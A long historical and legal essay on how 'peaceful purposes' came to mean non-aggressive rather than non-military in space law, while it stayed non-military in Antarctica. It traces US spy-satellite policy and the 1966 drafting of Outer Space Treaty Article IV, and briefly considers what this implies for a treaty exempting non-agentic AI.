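# How "peaceful purposes" changed meaning in space law and held in Antarctica, and what that implies for exempting non-agentic AI

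## The phrase "peaceful purposes" and why its meaning matters for AI rules

A peaceful-purposes clause is a treaty provision that limits a place or technology to peaceful use, or permits peaceful use of something the treaty otherwise restricts. During the Cold War, governments wrote such clauses, in nearly the same words, into one treaty for Antarctica and another for outer space. In Antarctica, states have taken the phrase to rule out all military measures. In orbit, however, armed forces run satellites for communications, navigation and spying, and their governments call that use peaceful. This difference matters to anyone who wants to ban something but permit its harmless form, because such a rule depends on the word for "harmless" keeping its meaning.

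The Antarctic Treaty came first. According to *Antarctic Treaty*, an overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, it grew out of the International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month research programme that began in July 1957 and brought scientists from twelve countries together on the continent. The twelve governments signed the treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it took effect on 23 June 1961. The text, the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), covers the area south of 60° South, including ice shelves, but does not affect states' rights on the high seas there. It freezes territorial claims, protects freedom of research, bans nuclear explosions and lets the parties that vote at its meetings inspect one another's stations. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed 29 of these voting or "consultative" parties in January 2026. Article I limits the continent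 to "peaceful purposes only" and bans military measures, but does not define "peaceful".

Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States opened the Outer Space Treaty for signature on 27 January 1967, and it came into force on 10 October. It applies to orbit as well as to the Moon and other celestial bodies. States may explore and use space freely, but they may not claim any of it as territory or put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. They are responsible for what their companies do in space as well as for what their own agencies do. The treaty had 116 parties at the start of 2025, according to *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), from the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). Latvia joined that May, according to NTI's *Outer Space Treaty*. "Peaceful purposes" occurs twice in the preamble and twice in Article IV, which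 reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not orbit, for peaceful use. The drafters did not define the phrase in this treaty either.

### Two readings of "peaceful"

"Peaceful" can mean non-military, which excludes all military activity, armed or not. It can also mean non-aggressive, which excludes only acts that break the ban on the threat or use of force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter.

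The non-military and non-aggressive readings lead to different conclusions about an air force's unarmed satellite that photographs other countries' airfields and missile sites. Gathering intelligence for an armed force is a military activity, so this use of space is not peaceful under the non-military reading. It is peaceful under the non-aggressive reading, because taking photographs from orbit neither threatens nor uses force against anyone.

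Even on the non-military reading, a military operator does not by itself rule out a use. Both treaties expressly let military personnel do scientific research, so someone who held that reading could accept the same air force flying the same camera to map sea ice for glaciologists. The binding peaceful-purposes sentence in Article IV covers only celestial bodies, so strictly it does not apply to a satellite in orbit. Governments argued about such satellites anyway, because since a 1958 General Assembly resolution they had spoken of keeping all of outer space for peaceful purposes, and they disagreed about what that commitment meant.

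Persoz (2023), in *Mitigating International Norms Through Contestation*, finds that many early space lawyers read "peaceful" as "non-military", while recent scholarship favours "non-aggressive" because of what states do. Wiggins (2024), in *False start*, a McGill University thesis on offensive uses of space, also finds that state practice gradually tied "peaceful" to "non-aggressive". *Peaceful Purposes*, a set of short notes by Cesari, Blount and Salmeri for the International Institute of Space Law, still describes the notion as ambiguous and contested. Salmeri does claim universal agreement that Article IV closes the Moon and other celestial bodies to all military activity, including defensive activity. "Universal" is probably too strong, because Persoz reports that France, when it signed the Moon Agreement (a follow-up treaty of 1979 that few states have joined), declared that the peaceful-use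 article there only reaffirmed the Charter's ban on force.

### How a treaty term gets its meaning

When a treaty leaves a word undefined, lawyers turn to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The convention is newer than both the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, but lawyers apply its rules of interpretation to older treaties as well because the International Court of Justice treats those rules as customary law, which binds states without their signature. Article 31 contains the general rule of interpretation, and Article 32 covers supplementary means.

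Under the general rule of treaty interpretation, the interpreter starts with good faith and the "ordinary meaning" of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter considers all of these together, and none automatically overrides the others.

The ordinary meaning of "peaceful" does little to help an interpreter, because the word has two senses in normal English. A peaceful neighbour is one who attacks nobody, while the peaceful use of atomic energy is its civilian use. An English dictionary also could not settle the meaning on its own, since the Antarctic Treaty has four equally authentic language versions and the Outer Space Treaty has five.

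Context means the rest of the treaty, including its preamble, and any agreement that all the parties made in connection with it. In the Antarctic Treaty, context nearly settles the meaning of "peaceful purposes", because a ban on military measures directly follows the phrase. The Outer Space Treaty is harder to interpret. Its Article III already requires states to respect the UN Charter in everything they do in space. If "peaceful" meant only "in keeping with the Charter", as the non-aggressive reading holds, reserving the Moon for peaceful purposes would add nothing to Article III, and interpreters are reluctant to treat a provision as redundant. Defenders of that reading can reply that if "peaceful" already excluded everything military, the article reserving the Moon would not have needed to ban bases and weapons tests by name. Each reading makes some of the text redundant, and the argument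 from context leans towards the non-military reading without proving it.

A treaty's object and purpose are what the parties made it to achieve. The Antarctic preamble expresses the aim that the continent should not become "the scene or object of international discord", and rival military bases would work against that aim. The Outer Space Treaty aims at peace and co-operation, and the air force's camera is a difficult case under it because the camera helps generals plan but also lets rivals count each other's missiles. Persoz notes that satellites came to help stabilise the nuclear stand-off and check compliance with arms treaties.

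Article 31 also requires the interpreter to consider any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning. The interpreter must also consider subsequent practice, meaning what the parties do in applying the treaty, if it establishes their agreement on how to interpret it. One state's habit is therefore not enough, and neither is a habit shared by the handful of states that own rockets, unless the others have accepted it. Acceptance can be hard to show. If the air force flies its camera for twenty years and no government protests, the other governments may agree that the flights are peaceful, or they may not know about them, not care, or lack the staff to follow the subject. Persoz gives these last three possibilities as reasons for not treating silence about military uses of space as consent.

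Article 32 covers the drafting records, or *travaux préparatoires*, such as successive drafts, minutes of meetings and delegates' speeches. An interpreter may use them to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, or to find one where Article 31 leaves the word ambiguous or obscure, or leads to an absurd result. Persoz takes the statements that governments made up to 1967 to favour the non-military reading. Yet the convention ranks these records below later practice, since an interpreter must take account of practice that shows agreement but doesn't have to consult the records. What governments did over the following decades can therefore outweigh what their delegates meant during the negotiations.

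A treaty's meaning can change while its text stays the same. Formal amendment is slow and visible. Every consultative party must agree to and ratify a change to the Antarctic Treaty. A change to the Outer Space Treaty takes effect only after a majority of the parties accept it (59 states, on 2025 numbers), and it binds only those that accept. Interpretation can change without meeting any such threshold and without a vote in any parliament. One government begins an activity and maintains that the treaty allows it, others copy it or keep quiet, and a lawyer who later looks for the parties' shared understanding finds that it differs from the founders'.

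A treaty's meaning can change in this way without abuse, because a text from 1959 or 1967 has to apply to machines its drafters never imagined, and some flexibility keeps it usable. But the process favours states that have the means to act, since they produce most of the practice. Persoz objects on roughly this ground. She argues that in matters of security, a state that fears its rivals arms itself, which frightens them into doing the same (political scientists call this the security dilemma), so the resulting practice reflects the balance of power. She concludes that interpreters should give practice less weight relative to the other tools of interpretation. Her objection is strongest where lawyers infer agreement from silence or from the conduct of a few states, and weaker where many states openly endorse the newer meaning, because Article 31 does not make their agreement depend on good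 motives.

### Purpose, activity and feature tests

How much the word "peaceful" excludes depends on how it is read. Drafters must also decide what kind of fact determines whether a given thing is excluded.

They can write a purpose test, which permits or forbids an activity according to what it is for. "Exclusively for peaceful purposes" is a rule of this sort. Whether the air force's satellite passes depends on why the air force wants the photographs, and it may have several reasons at once, such as choosing targets, watching for a surprise attack, and checking that a rival is keeping to an arms treaty. The satellite is dual-use, meaning that it serves both permitted and forbidden ends. Outsiders cannot tell its purpose from the hardware, and the purpose can change overnight without any change to the satellite. The test's effect therefore depends heavily on who judges the purpose. Under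 a self-judging clause, each party decides for itself whether it complies. The Outer Space Treaty contains no explicit clause of this kind, but it sets up no body with power to overrule a state's account of its own satellite, and NTI finds no specific compliance measures in it.

An activity test depends on what someone does, regardless of why. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on testing weapons on celestial bodies works this way, so a state that tested a weapon on the Moon for purely defensive reasons would still break it. If a rule banned photographing military sites from orbit, an air force would break it even when it used the pictures to verify disarmament. If the rule banned only weapons tests and manoeuvres, the air force could take the same pictures to plan a war. Evidence of activity is easier to get than evidence of motive, since other states can track a satellite's orbit and work out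 which sites lie beneath it, although they may not learn where its camera points. But drafters have to name the activities in advance, and new ones turn up later.

A feature test judges an object or system by what its design allows it to do. The ban on placing objects that carry nuclear weapons in orbit is close to a feature test, because an object carrying a warhead breaks the ban even if its owner promises never to fire it. The air force's satellite carries no weapon, so it passes a feature test about weapons. It might fail one about cameras, such as a limit on how small an object the lens can make out, even if it had photographed nothing but forests. A civilian mapping satellite with the same lens would also fail, which is the main drawback of a feature test. The advantage is that an inspector with access to the hardware can apply the test before launch, without waiting for misconduct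 or relying on anybody's stated intentions. But such thresholds become outdated as lenses improve and ordinary firms come to want capabilities that only air forces once had.

### The question for AI

A treaty that restricted AI agents would raise the same drafting problem. Agentic AI pursues goals by planning and taking actions in the world. Non-agentic AI is meant to explain, predict or answer questions without goals of its own or means of acting. One such design is the Scientist AI proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Governments that feared agents might still want the answers non-agentic AI could give, so they might write an exemption that expressly permits it. "Non-agentic" would then need a lasting meaning, as "peaceful" did. It might come to cover only systems that cannot plan and act, much as "peaceful" can mean non-military, or it might stretch to systems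 that act but have so far done no harm, much as "peaceful" can mean non-aggressive. The drafters would have to decide whether a system qualifies by its developer's purpose, its conduct or its built-in abilities, and the parties' later practice could still change the answer. This parallel is an inference from space and polar law, and no such AI treaty exists to test it. The AI case looks harder in one respect, because an operator may be able to turn a system that only answers questions into part of an agent by connecting it to tools and letting its answers trigger actions.

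## Spy satellites and the dispute over "peaceful", 1957 to 1965

In 1956 the United States held something close to the non-military reading of "peaceful", and it wanted inspectors to enforce it. That November the National Security Council, where the president discusses defence and foreign policy with senior officials, adopted the aim that states should send objects into outer space "exclusively for peaceful and scientific purposes" and that, once a system of control was working, nobody should build such objects for military use. The text is in a footnote to the Council's *Preliminary U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (1958). Taken literally, the aim ruled out spy satellites as well as weapons.

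American diplomats took the idea to the United Nations in January 1957, when they proposed international inspection of space-vehicle tests. In August, Canada, France, Britain and the United States more modestly proposed a technical committee to design an inspection system that could ensure launches were peaceful. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Six days later Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, offered to open talks at once on controlling "outer space missiles".

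Until then, Washington had tied space to a larger disarmament package. The Harvard Crimson's *Dulles Says U.S. Ready to Talk* (1957) reported that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles offered that same month to separate the two, an apparent reversal of policy. The Associated Press reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Russian U.N. Delegation Declines U.S. Proposals of Missile Control* (1957) that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, spoke after Lodge and ignored the offer. The General Assembly endorsed the inspection study anyway. Lodge told delegates in November 1958 that the American offer still stood, according to the summary record in the UN General Assembly's *Question of the peaceful use of outer space* (1958).

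These offers show how American officials used "peaceful" in public, but they are weaker evidence of a settled legal view, because each government proposed terms for non-military space that would mainly have disadvantaged the other. The same rockets served missiles and space flight, so controls on launches would have slowed Soviet missile work too. A Czechoslovak delegate complained in the 1958 debate that Washington simply wanted to ban or inspect intercontinental missiles, which only the Soviet Union then had. Moscow's proposal would have banned all military use of "cosmic space", but it also required states to give up their military bases abroad, a condition aimed at the United States.

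### Reconnaissance and the freedom of space

The American armed forces wanted a reconnaissance satellite before the country had a scientific one. It was unclear whether such a satellite could legally fly over other countries. States claim sovereignty over the air above them and can exclude foreign aircraft from it, but in the 1950s they had not agreed how high that airspace went.

On the day Lodge spoke, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, told the National Security Council that one aim of the American satellite programme was to establish the freedom of outer space (National Security Council, 1957). The Soviets had "proved very helpful", he said, because Sputnik had passed over practically every country and nobody had protested. He thought this mattered most for reconnaissance satellites. He was more explicit the following July, when he said that to look behind the Iron Curtain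 from orbit, the United States would first have to establish the doctrine that space was free (National Security Council, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 374th NSC Meeting*, 1958). At that meeting President Eisenhower approved, for planning purposes, a programme with eight test satellites that would cross the Soviet Union. So while Lodge was in New York offering inspected, exclusively peaceful launches, his government was preparing launches that could hardly have passed such an inspection.

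Víctor Andrés Belaúnde, Peru's delegate, drew the same lesson from Sputnik, telling the UN in 1958 that the absence of protest seemed to have set a tacit precedent against sovereignty in space. But American officials knew that a government that let a scientific satellite pass overhead had not agreed to be photographed from space. In their August 1958 policy paper, NSC 5814/1, they wrote that states might have implicitly consented to scientific satellites during the International Geophysical Year, but that this consent did not necessarily cover other kinds of satellite or later years. They added that the rules the United States should favour would depend partly on "what activities the United States wishes to be free to engage in".

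### The National Security Council papers of 1958 and 1959

NSC 5814/1 still used "peaceful" in the old way. It warned that any use of space might have "some degree of military or other non-peaceful application", which makes military uses one kind of non-peaceful use. It did not order anyone to define the word, but it called reconnaissance satellites critically important and told officials to urgently seek a "political framework" that would present them in the most favourable light. It also drew a comparison with Antarctica, where the United States had proposed a treaty. If states could agree on permissible activities in space, as Washington hoped they would in Antarctica, they might avoid or postpone the question of sovereignty.

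The same paper contains early doubts about inspection. A working group had reported in March 1958 that a state could obtain much of the test data for a ballistic missile under cover of a peaceful space programme, because the technology was largely the same. Even if an inspector confirmed that a rocket carried only scientific instruments, the launch could therefore still serve as a useful missile test.

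Diplomats meanwhile began to separate co-operation in space from the control of space. When the General Assembly was considering a committee on the peaceful uses of space, the Department of State instructed its UN mission by telegram to keep references to the control of space out of the American resolution. The department thought the Disarmament Commission should handle how to ensure "exclusively" peaceful use, so the UN could discuss peaceful uses in one body and how to check them in another.

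A later National Security Council paper, *U.S. Policy on Outer Space* (NSC 5918, 17 December 1959), noted that neither the United States nor any other state had yet offered a definition of "peaceful". It proposed a study of what "peaceful uses of outer space" meant for national security, so that the United States could define the phrase in the way that best served its interests.

On the next page of the draft, two groups of agencies proposed different wording on arms control. The State Department, NASA and three other civilian offices wanted a study of the safeguards that would keep space peaceful. The Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to prevent any agreement that left the United States at a net disadvantage, and to require enforceable guarantees before accepting major limits on military use. They added a footnote to the word "peaceful" that read, "This does not necessarily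 exclude military applications." Sixteen months earlier, NSC 5814/1 had classed military uses as non-peaceful.

The draft did not become policy in that form. The National Security Council's *Eisenhower Directive* (1959) contains excerpts from the wording of 26 January 1960, in which the paragraphs that came before and after the definition study in the draft are consecutive. One clause still refers to studies in paragraph "45(a) and (b)", although they now appear in paragraph 43, so someone seems to have cut text without updating the cross-reference. The council therefore probably dropped the study. The excerpts also lack the military footnote and largely follow the civilian agencies' wording on safeguards.

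But the final wording helped spy satellites in another way. Officials were to use them as soon as was reasonably practicable, within limits set by the president, and to consider claiming a right of transit for orbiting objects "not equipped to inflict injury or damage". This is a test of an object's features, so an unarmed satellite with a camera passes it whatever "peaceful" means.

### What the 1962 committee refused

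American satellites had been returning photographs of the Soviet Union since August 1960, and by 1962 Soviet diplomats were asking the UN to condemn the practice. A presidential directive of 26 May 1962 assigned officials to develop a common policy. They came from the State and Defense departments, the CIA, NASA, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites and whose existence was secret. As the Committee on Satellite Reconnaissance Policy, they wrote the top-secret *Report on Political and Informational Aspects of Satellite Reconnaissance Policy*, which reached President Kennedy in early July. After the National Security Council discussed it on 10 July, he accepted its recommendations but asked for further study of a separate agreement on weapons in orbit.

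The committee acknowledged that the programme was "clearly military", whatever Washington said about it. It thought that foreign governments muddled the distinctions between peaceful and aggressive, military and civilian, and legal and illegal. An opponent could argue "with considerable appeal" that states should prohibit satellite reconnaissance as non-peaceful.

Their legal answer was that an unarmed satellite does not break the UN Charter's ban on force. The committee added that space, like the high seas, belongs to nobody, so a satellite may observe the ground just as a ship outside territorial waters may lawfully observe the shore. It also pointed out that no government had objected to photographs taken by astronauts or by Tiros, an American weather satellite.

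The argument from practice is the weakest of these, because Tiros photographed clouds, and a government that welcomed better forecasts might still object strongly to pictures of its missile sites. The committee conceded that the satellites differed in performance but thought the precedent helped show that "photographic satellites of any kind are permissible". It recommended looking into whether officials should occasionally call Tiros and its successor Nimbus "photographic" satellites, to make the public more comfortable with photography from space. A government that then objected to photographic satellites in general would also be objecting to weather satellites.

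The committee also advised officials to avoid the word "reconnaissance" in public as far as they could and to speak of "observation" or "photographic" satellites instead. They should take no position "declaring or implying" that reconnaissance was not a peaceful use. They should describe military launches by the broad aims of the whole military space programme and never give the mission of a particular satellite.

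One recommendation listed what American officials should tell selected allies and neutrals in private that the United States could not accept:

- declarations of the precise purpose of all satellites
- declarations of the equipment of all satellites
- a general duty to give advance notice of launches and orbits
- inspection of satellites before launch
- a specific definition of peaceful uses "which does not embrace unlimited observation"

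The committee thus rejected both a restrictive definition of "peaceful" and the means of verifying it in the same recommendation. It did not explain why, but its stated aims, which included freedom to operate and protection against disclosure, suggest a reason. If the definition had excluded spying, the United States would have been violating it, and declarations or inspections would have proved that. Even without such a definition, inspections would have shown rivals how good the cameras were and given critics evidence for a campaign against them, although the cameras broke no agreed rule. By avoiding both, the United States could keep calling its satellites peaceful without showing anyone what they did.

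The committee allowed exceptions to this refusal for specifically defined disarmament agreements. It also stood by an American proposal to ban weapons of mass destruction from orbit and to enforce the ban by inspecting all missile and space launches. This was a real concession on paper, because an inspector looking for a warhead might well have noticed a camera. But the proposal was part of a plan for "general and complete disarmament", which had little prospect of early agreement.

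Some officials wanted to offer advance notice of launches to reduce the risk of war. All the committee members except the one from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed this, because notice would help the Soviet Union take countermeasures against the satellites. The agency's member answered that leaving launches out of the package would look like "an undue and even a suspicious concern". His objection identified a real drawback of the policy. The committee itself admitted that secrecy kept the United States from explaining its position to friendly governments and risked isolating it in negotiations over seemingly minor points.

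The committee also thought the United States was unlikely to gain wide support at the UN for a positive right of reconnaissance, and it recommended building acceptance through private talks and careful wording. American officials were thus deliberately limiting what other governments could know about the practice, which weakens any later claim that those governments agreed to it by staying silent.

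### Gore's formula

The public version came five months later. In December 1962, Albert Gore Sr., a senator from Tennessee on the American delegation, told the General Assembly's First Committee that states should use space only for peaceful, "that is, non-aggressive and beneficial", purposes. Under this non-aggressive reading of "peaceful", he proposed to judge any space activity, military or not, by whether it was consistent with the UN Charter and other legal obligations.

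Gore argued that there was no workable line between military and non-military uses of space. American and Soviet astronauts were members of their armed forces, and a navigation satellite could guide a submarine as easily as a merchant ship. He concluded that any nation could use satellites to observe and gather information.

His examples do show that a rule against everything with a military connection would exclude much that nobody wanted to forbid, but they don't show that every case is doubtful. A satellite that an armed force builds to photograph an adversary's missile sites is easy to classify, and in July Gore's own government had classified it as clearly military. The hard borderline cases gave the United States a reason to abandon the distinction in the easy cases too, where it would have counted against its own satellites.

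### The Soviet clause and the 1963 Declaration

The Soviet Union, by contrast, wanted the UN to condemn spy satellites. Its 1962 draft of basic principles for space called the use of satellites to collect intelligence on foreign territory "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of outer space". *Fall 1965 Meeting of the Legal Subcommittee* (Hand, 1965) traces what became of this clause. F. Ned Hand was an Air Force colonel and lawyer who represented the Defense Department on the American delegation to the legal subcommittee of COPUOS.

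Soviet delegates kept the clause in the draft principles that they defended in April and May 1963. In a separate draft on rescue and return, they also proposed that states need not hand back a space vehicle found to carry intelligence-gathering devices. The clause in the principles was an activity test, while the one on return was a feature test that a state could apply by opening the wreckage. Neither covered military activity as a whole. The United Arab Republic (Egypt's name at the time), a neutral state, proposed a broader text that would have limited all activities in space to peaceful uses.

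None of this wording survived in the Declaration of Legal Principles, a non-binding resolution on the exploration and use of space that the General Assembly adopted unanimously on 13 December 1963. The declaration stated that exploration should benefit all mankind and that states must act in accordance with international law, including the UN Charter, but it did not mention intelligence satellites.

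Hand described the resolution as a compromise but did not explain why Moscow gave way. Historians usually point to the Soviet Union's own satellites. Its first successful photographic reconnaissance satellite flew in April 1962 under the cover name Kosmos 4, and by the end of 1963 the clause would have condemned a working Soviet programme. They also point to better relations after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which made a general compromise on space easier to reach.

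Soviet self-interest is a plausible explanation, but the dates do not fit perfectly, because Soviet delegates were still defending the clause a year after Kosmos 4. Perhaps the Soviet Union came to see its satellites as worth protecting only once they supplied photographs regularly. Events in Geneva in March 1964 offer some support for this view. Neutral states, above all India, pressed to limit space to peaceful uses, by which they meant non-military uses. The Soviet Union and the United States had military programmes that India's rule would have stopped, and their delegations both argued that the question belonged in the disarmament talks.

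Although the Soviet Union had given up its text, Hand reported that delegates from the Soviet bloc went on condemning espionage from space and now based their case on the Declaration itself. They could argue that spying did not benefit all mankind or promote international understanding. The United States relied on the same resolution, which had passed unanimously, as authority for flying its satellites over other countries.

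### Astronauts, wreckage and disputed words

The disagreement began to matter in practice when the legal subcommittee tried to write a convention on helping astronauts in distress and returning them and their spacecraft to the launching state. The Soviet draft of March 1964 promised to return objects launched "for purposes of peaceful exploration and use of outer space". By October the condition had changed, so that states would return crews and objects launched "in accordance with the Declaration of Legal Principles". Soviet delegates kept this wording in September 1965. A parallel Hungarian draft on liability for damage would have denied every defence to a state whose space activity was "unlawful".

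In the 1965 debate the Soviet delegate asked whether states would have to return a bomb on a "silver platter". Hungary's delegate argued that the Declaration made astronauts "envoys of mankind" only while they were doing something peaceful. Otherwise, the delegate said, they were soldiers or spies, and a state that found them had to give them first aid but did not have to send them home. These remarks were aimed at the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a crewed space station that the US Air Force was planning and that a Soviet general had already attacked in print.

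The American delegation replied that the duty to return astronauts was unconditional. It also objected to any standard so subjective that one party could apply it or not in its own "arbitrary opinion". This objection is serious, because under the Soviet wording the state holding an astronaut would have decided whether the flight was lawful. But it also applies to the American position on satellites. In 1962 the United States had refused declarations and inspection, which left each launching state to judge its own compliance.

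Support for a "peaceful" condition went beyond the Soviet bloc. According to the *Report of the United States Delegation to the Legal Sub-Committee* (Gaither, 1965), Argentina and Mexico backed the Soviet argument, while Italy, India, Japan and Brazil favoured a qualification such as "peaceful use". Austria thought such a clause would be hard to oppose if the convention also included an acceptable way to settle disputes, which would have answered the complaint about arbitrary opinion. India told the subcommittee that duties under the convention should arise only from peaceful activities. Mexico wanted to exclude military activities too, but its delegate accepted that some served peaceful purposes, so not every supporter of the condition read "peaceful" as strictly as India did.

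Gaither, a member of the American delegation, blamed the deadlock mainly on the Vietnam War. He believed the Soviet Union did not want new agreements with the United States while the war continued, and he noted that Soviet delegates had not responded to private American proposals from April that should have met their earlier demands. He may well be right about Soviet motives, but the war explains less about the positions of Italy, Japan and Brazil, whose delegates had no obvious reason to obstruct an agreement with the United States.

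Hand took the wording more seriously. He argued that if the United States accepted a duty limited to flights "in accordance with the Declaration", it would concede that some flights were not. Everyone knew which flights the Soviet bloc had in mind, so the lawfulness of American military satellites would become an open question again. Objecting was also awkward, because the United States seemed to be "against discouraging sin", in his phrase, and had to defend military uses to one group of states and spying to another.

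He expected the State Department to be tempted to accept the condition, rely on its own interpretation and play down the other side's, and he advised against it. He wrote that when the parties dispute the meaning of the words they adopt, the result "is not an agreement". He feared that the Soviet bloc, the neutral states and the newly independent countries might together pass a resolution against observation satellites. He expected India's supporters to settle for a partial victory, and Moscow to lead the attack on spying while perhaps resisting a ban on other military uses. An ambiguous condition with a hostile interpretation already on record would make the American position harder to defend.

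Hand advocated a military programme, and he applied his principle selectively. He recommended insisting that the UN resolutions of 1961 and 1963 had already given the United States the right to fly observation satellites and to use space for "nonaggressive military purposes". Yet he had just shown that the Soviet bloc read the 1963 resolution as condemning espionage. By his own standard, the Declaration was not an agreement on spy satellites either. The governments that turned its principles into a treaty the following year still read "peaceful" differently.

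## How Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty was written

Article IV is the only article of the Outer Space Treaty that deals directly with weapons and armed forces. It has one rule about weapons of mass destruction for all of space, and much stricter rules that apply only to the Moon and other celestial bodies.

### What the five sentences cover

In the first paragraph of Article IV, a single sentence, states undertake not to put objects carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit around the Earth, install such weapons on celestial bodies, or station them in outer space "in any other ...". The rule comes from a resolution that the General Assembly adopted unanimously on 17 October 1963, which the preamble to the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* recalls. Bin Cheng was professor of air and space law at the University of London and a leading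 critic of the American reading of "peaceful". In *The Legal Status of Outer Space and Relevant Issues*, Cheng (1983) points out that the sentence names Earth orbits separately from outer space, so it covers satellites in orbit regardless of where outer space legally begins, which states have never agreed on.

The other four sentences form the second paragraph. The first of these reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". The second forbids military bases, installations and fortifications, tests of any type of weapon, and military manoeuvres "on celestial bodies", which include the Moon. The third permits the use of military personnel for scientific research or other peaceful work, and the fourth permits "any equipment or facility necessary for peaceful exploration" of these bodies. Like the peaceful-purposes sentence, both permissions depend on purpose,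 so soldiers may go to the Moon to collect rocks but not to rehearse a battle.

The second paragraph does not apply to the empty space between celestial bodies, where the Earth's satellites fly. Cheng concludes that states may use that space for any military purpose except stationing weapons of mass destruction there. An armed force can therefore put a camera, a radio relay for submarines or even a conventional gun in orbit, and test the gun, without breaking Article IV. It can also send a nuclear missile through space, because on the usual view a missile that falls back to Earth without completing an orbit has not been stationed there. Article III still requires states to act "in accordance with international law, including the Charter of the United Nations". Having the gun in orbit would not by itself violate the Charter, though firing it at another country's satellite normally would.

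### The American and Soviet drafts

On 7 May 1966 President Johnson asked Arthur Goldberg, his ambassador to the UN, to seek early talks on a treaty about celestial bodies (Johnson, *Statement by the President on the Need for a Treaty*, 1966). The United States sent its draft to the chairman of COPUOS with a letter dated 16 June (United Nations, *Draft Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies*, 1966). The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs lists a Soviet letter of the same date with a rival draft.

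Austria's delegate observed in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Fifty-Eighth Meeting* (1966) that the American draft took much from the Antarctic Treaty and applied only to the Moon and other celestial bodies. The Soviet draft covered all of outer space and largely repeated the Declaration of Legal Principles of 1963.

The Soviet Union wanted the wider scope partly because of nuclear weapons. Its delegate, Platon Morozov, argued on 19 July that states could hardly forbid such weapons on celestial bodies without mentioning orbit, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Sixty-Second Meeting* (1966). Goldberg agreed early in the session to widen the treaty. As a result, freedom of exploration, the ban on territorial claims, the duty to respect the Charter and the rule on weapons of mass destruction came to apply in orbit.

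Both drafts had confined the peaceful-purposes sentence to celestial bodies from the start. The United Arab Republic complained about this limit on the day Morozov spoke. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about much else that summer, but neither had offered to keep its armed forces out of orbit.

### The request for a peaceful orbit

The legal subcommittee of COPUOS met in Geneva from 12 July to 4 August. Eight delegations wanted it to extend peaceful use to all of outer space, or at least to consider doing so. The United Arab Republic and Canada raised the matter on 3 August, and India, Austria, Japan, Brazil, Mexico and Iran followed the next day.

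India's delegate, Krishna Rao, was the most forceful. In the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting* (1966), he called the treaty meaningless unless it reserved outer space for peaceful purposes and banned military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there. He noted that the other articles spoke of "outer space, including the moon and other celestial bodies", while this paragraph omitted outer space. A reader could infer that the treaty licensed non-peaceful uses of space, which India believed customary law did not allow. He added that the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space should consider changing its name to match.

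Brazil thought that leaving outer space out of the peaceful-purposes sentence contradicted the General Assembly's resolutions and the UN's entire approach to space. Iran suggested wording that would have added it. Mexico had said in July that the treaty should apply above all to the space around the Earth, so that strategists could not test weapons there. Hungary, a Soviet ally, endorsed India's remarks on the article, although the Soviet Union was not offering what India wanted.

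Neither power agreed. Cheng cites the American delegation's remarks of 22 July and the Soviet delegation's of 25 July as clear rejections of complete demilitarisation, and notes that both refused to consider it apart from general disarmament, as they had when India pressed them in 1964. When the subcommittee reconvened in New York in September, Goldberg recalled that after Geneva his government had thought only two questions of substance remained, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-Third Meeting* (1966). The eight delegations' request was not one of them; the two were visits to installations on celestial bodies and reports on activities there.

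Six of the eight nevertheless sponsored the draft resolution that commended the treaty in December. The catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Conclusion of an international treaty on principles governing the activities of States* (1966) lists Austria, Brazil, Canada, Iran, Japan and Mexico among the sponsors. Their sponsorship shows that they accepted the narrower text, but not that they had come to regard military satellites as peaceful. Japan had explained its reasoning on 13 July. It thought that states should undertake all space activities for peaceful purposes, but it wanted a treaty soon and could accept one that applied this requirement only to celestial bodies.

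### Installations and equipment

A working group met from 27 July to 3 August and produced a near-final version of Article IV, which appears in the United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966). Two expressions are in square brackets, with a note that the members had not agreed on them. One is "installations", in the list of things forbidden on celestial bodies, and the other is "and equipment", in the sentence permitting military personnel.

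The Soviet Union wanted to ban military "installations", and the final treaty includes that word. The American text of 1 August prohibited only military "bases and fortifications", the same pair that the Antarctic Treaty names. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventieth Meeting* (1966), Goldberg objected that "installation" was far too vague. His objection was reasonable, since almost any fixed device that an army owned might count as one. But under the narrower American wording, a government could have argued that an unstaffed military radar on the Moon was neither a base nor a fortification, because it had no garrison and no walls.

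The United States wanted to permit military equipment as well as personnel. Its text of 1 August allowed "any types of personnel or equipment" for scientific research or other peaceful purposes. Goldberg explained that military research had produced much of the equipment used in space, including the rockets that carried astronauts. He said his wording would still keep a nuclear-armed rocket off the Moon, because nobody could claim that it was there for research. Britain agreed that military origin should not rule out equipment whose use was plainly peaceful.

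Morozov accepted military personnel on celestial bodies but rejected military equipment, even for research, because the equipment might lead to activities that were not peaceful. Mongolia feared a loophole, and Bulgaria thought that banning the equipment would firmly guarantee peaceful use. The Soviet position would have been easier to check, because an inspector could identify military hardware without establishing why it was there. But it might also have grounded the astronauts. Morozov dismissed the example of their rockets as an obvious case, but he offered no rule to distinguish them from the equipment he wanted to exclude.

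The final treaty leaves "and equipment" out of the sentence on personnel and adds a separate sentence permitting any equipment or facility necessary for peaceful exploration. "Any" is broad enough to include a rocket that began as a missile. But the necessity requirement is new, and the sentence covers only exploration, whereas the American draft covered every peaceful purpose. The sentence also omits the word "military", so the Soviet Union did not have to sign an express permission for military equipment.

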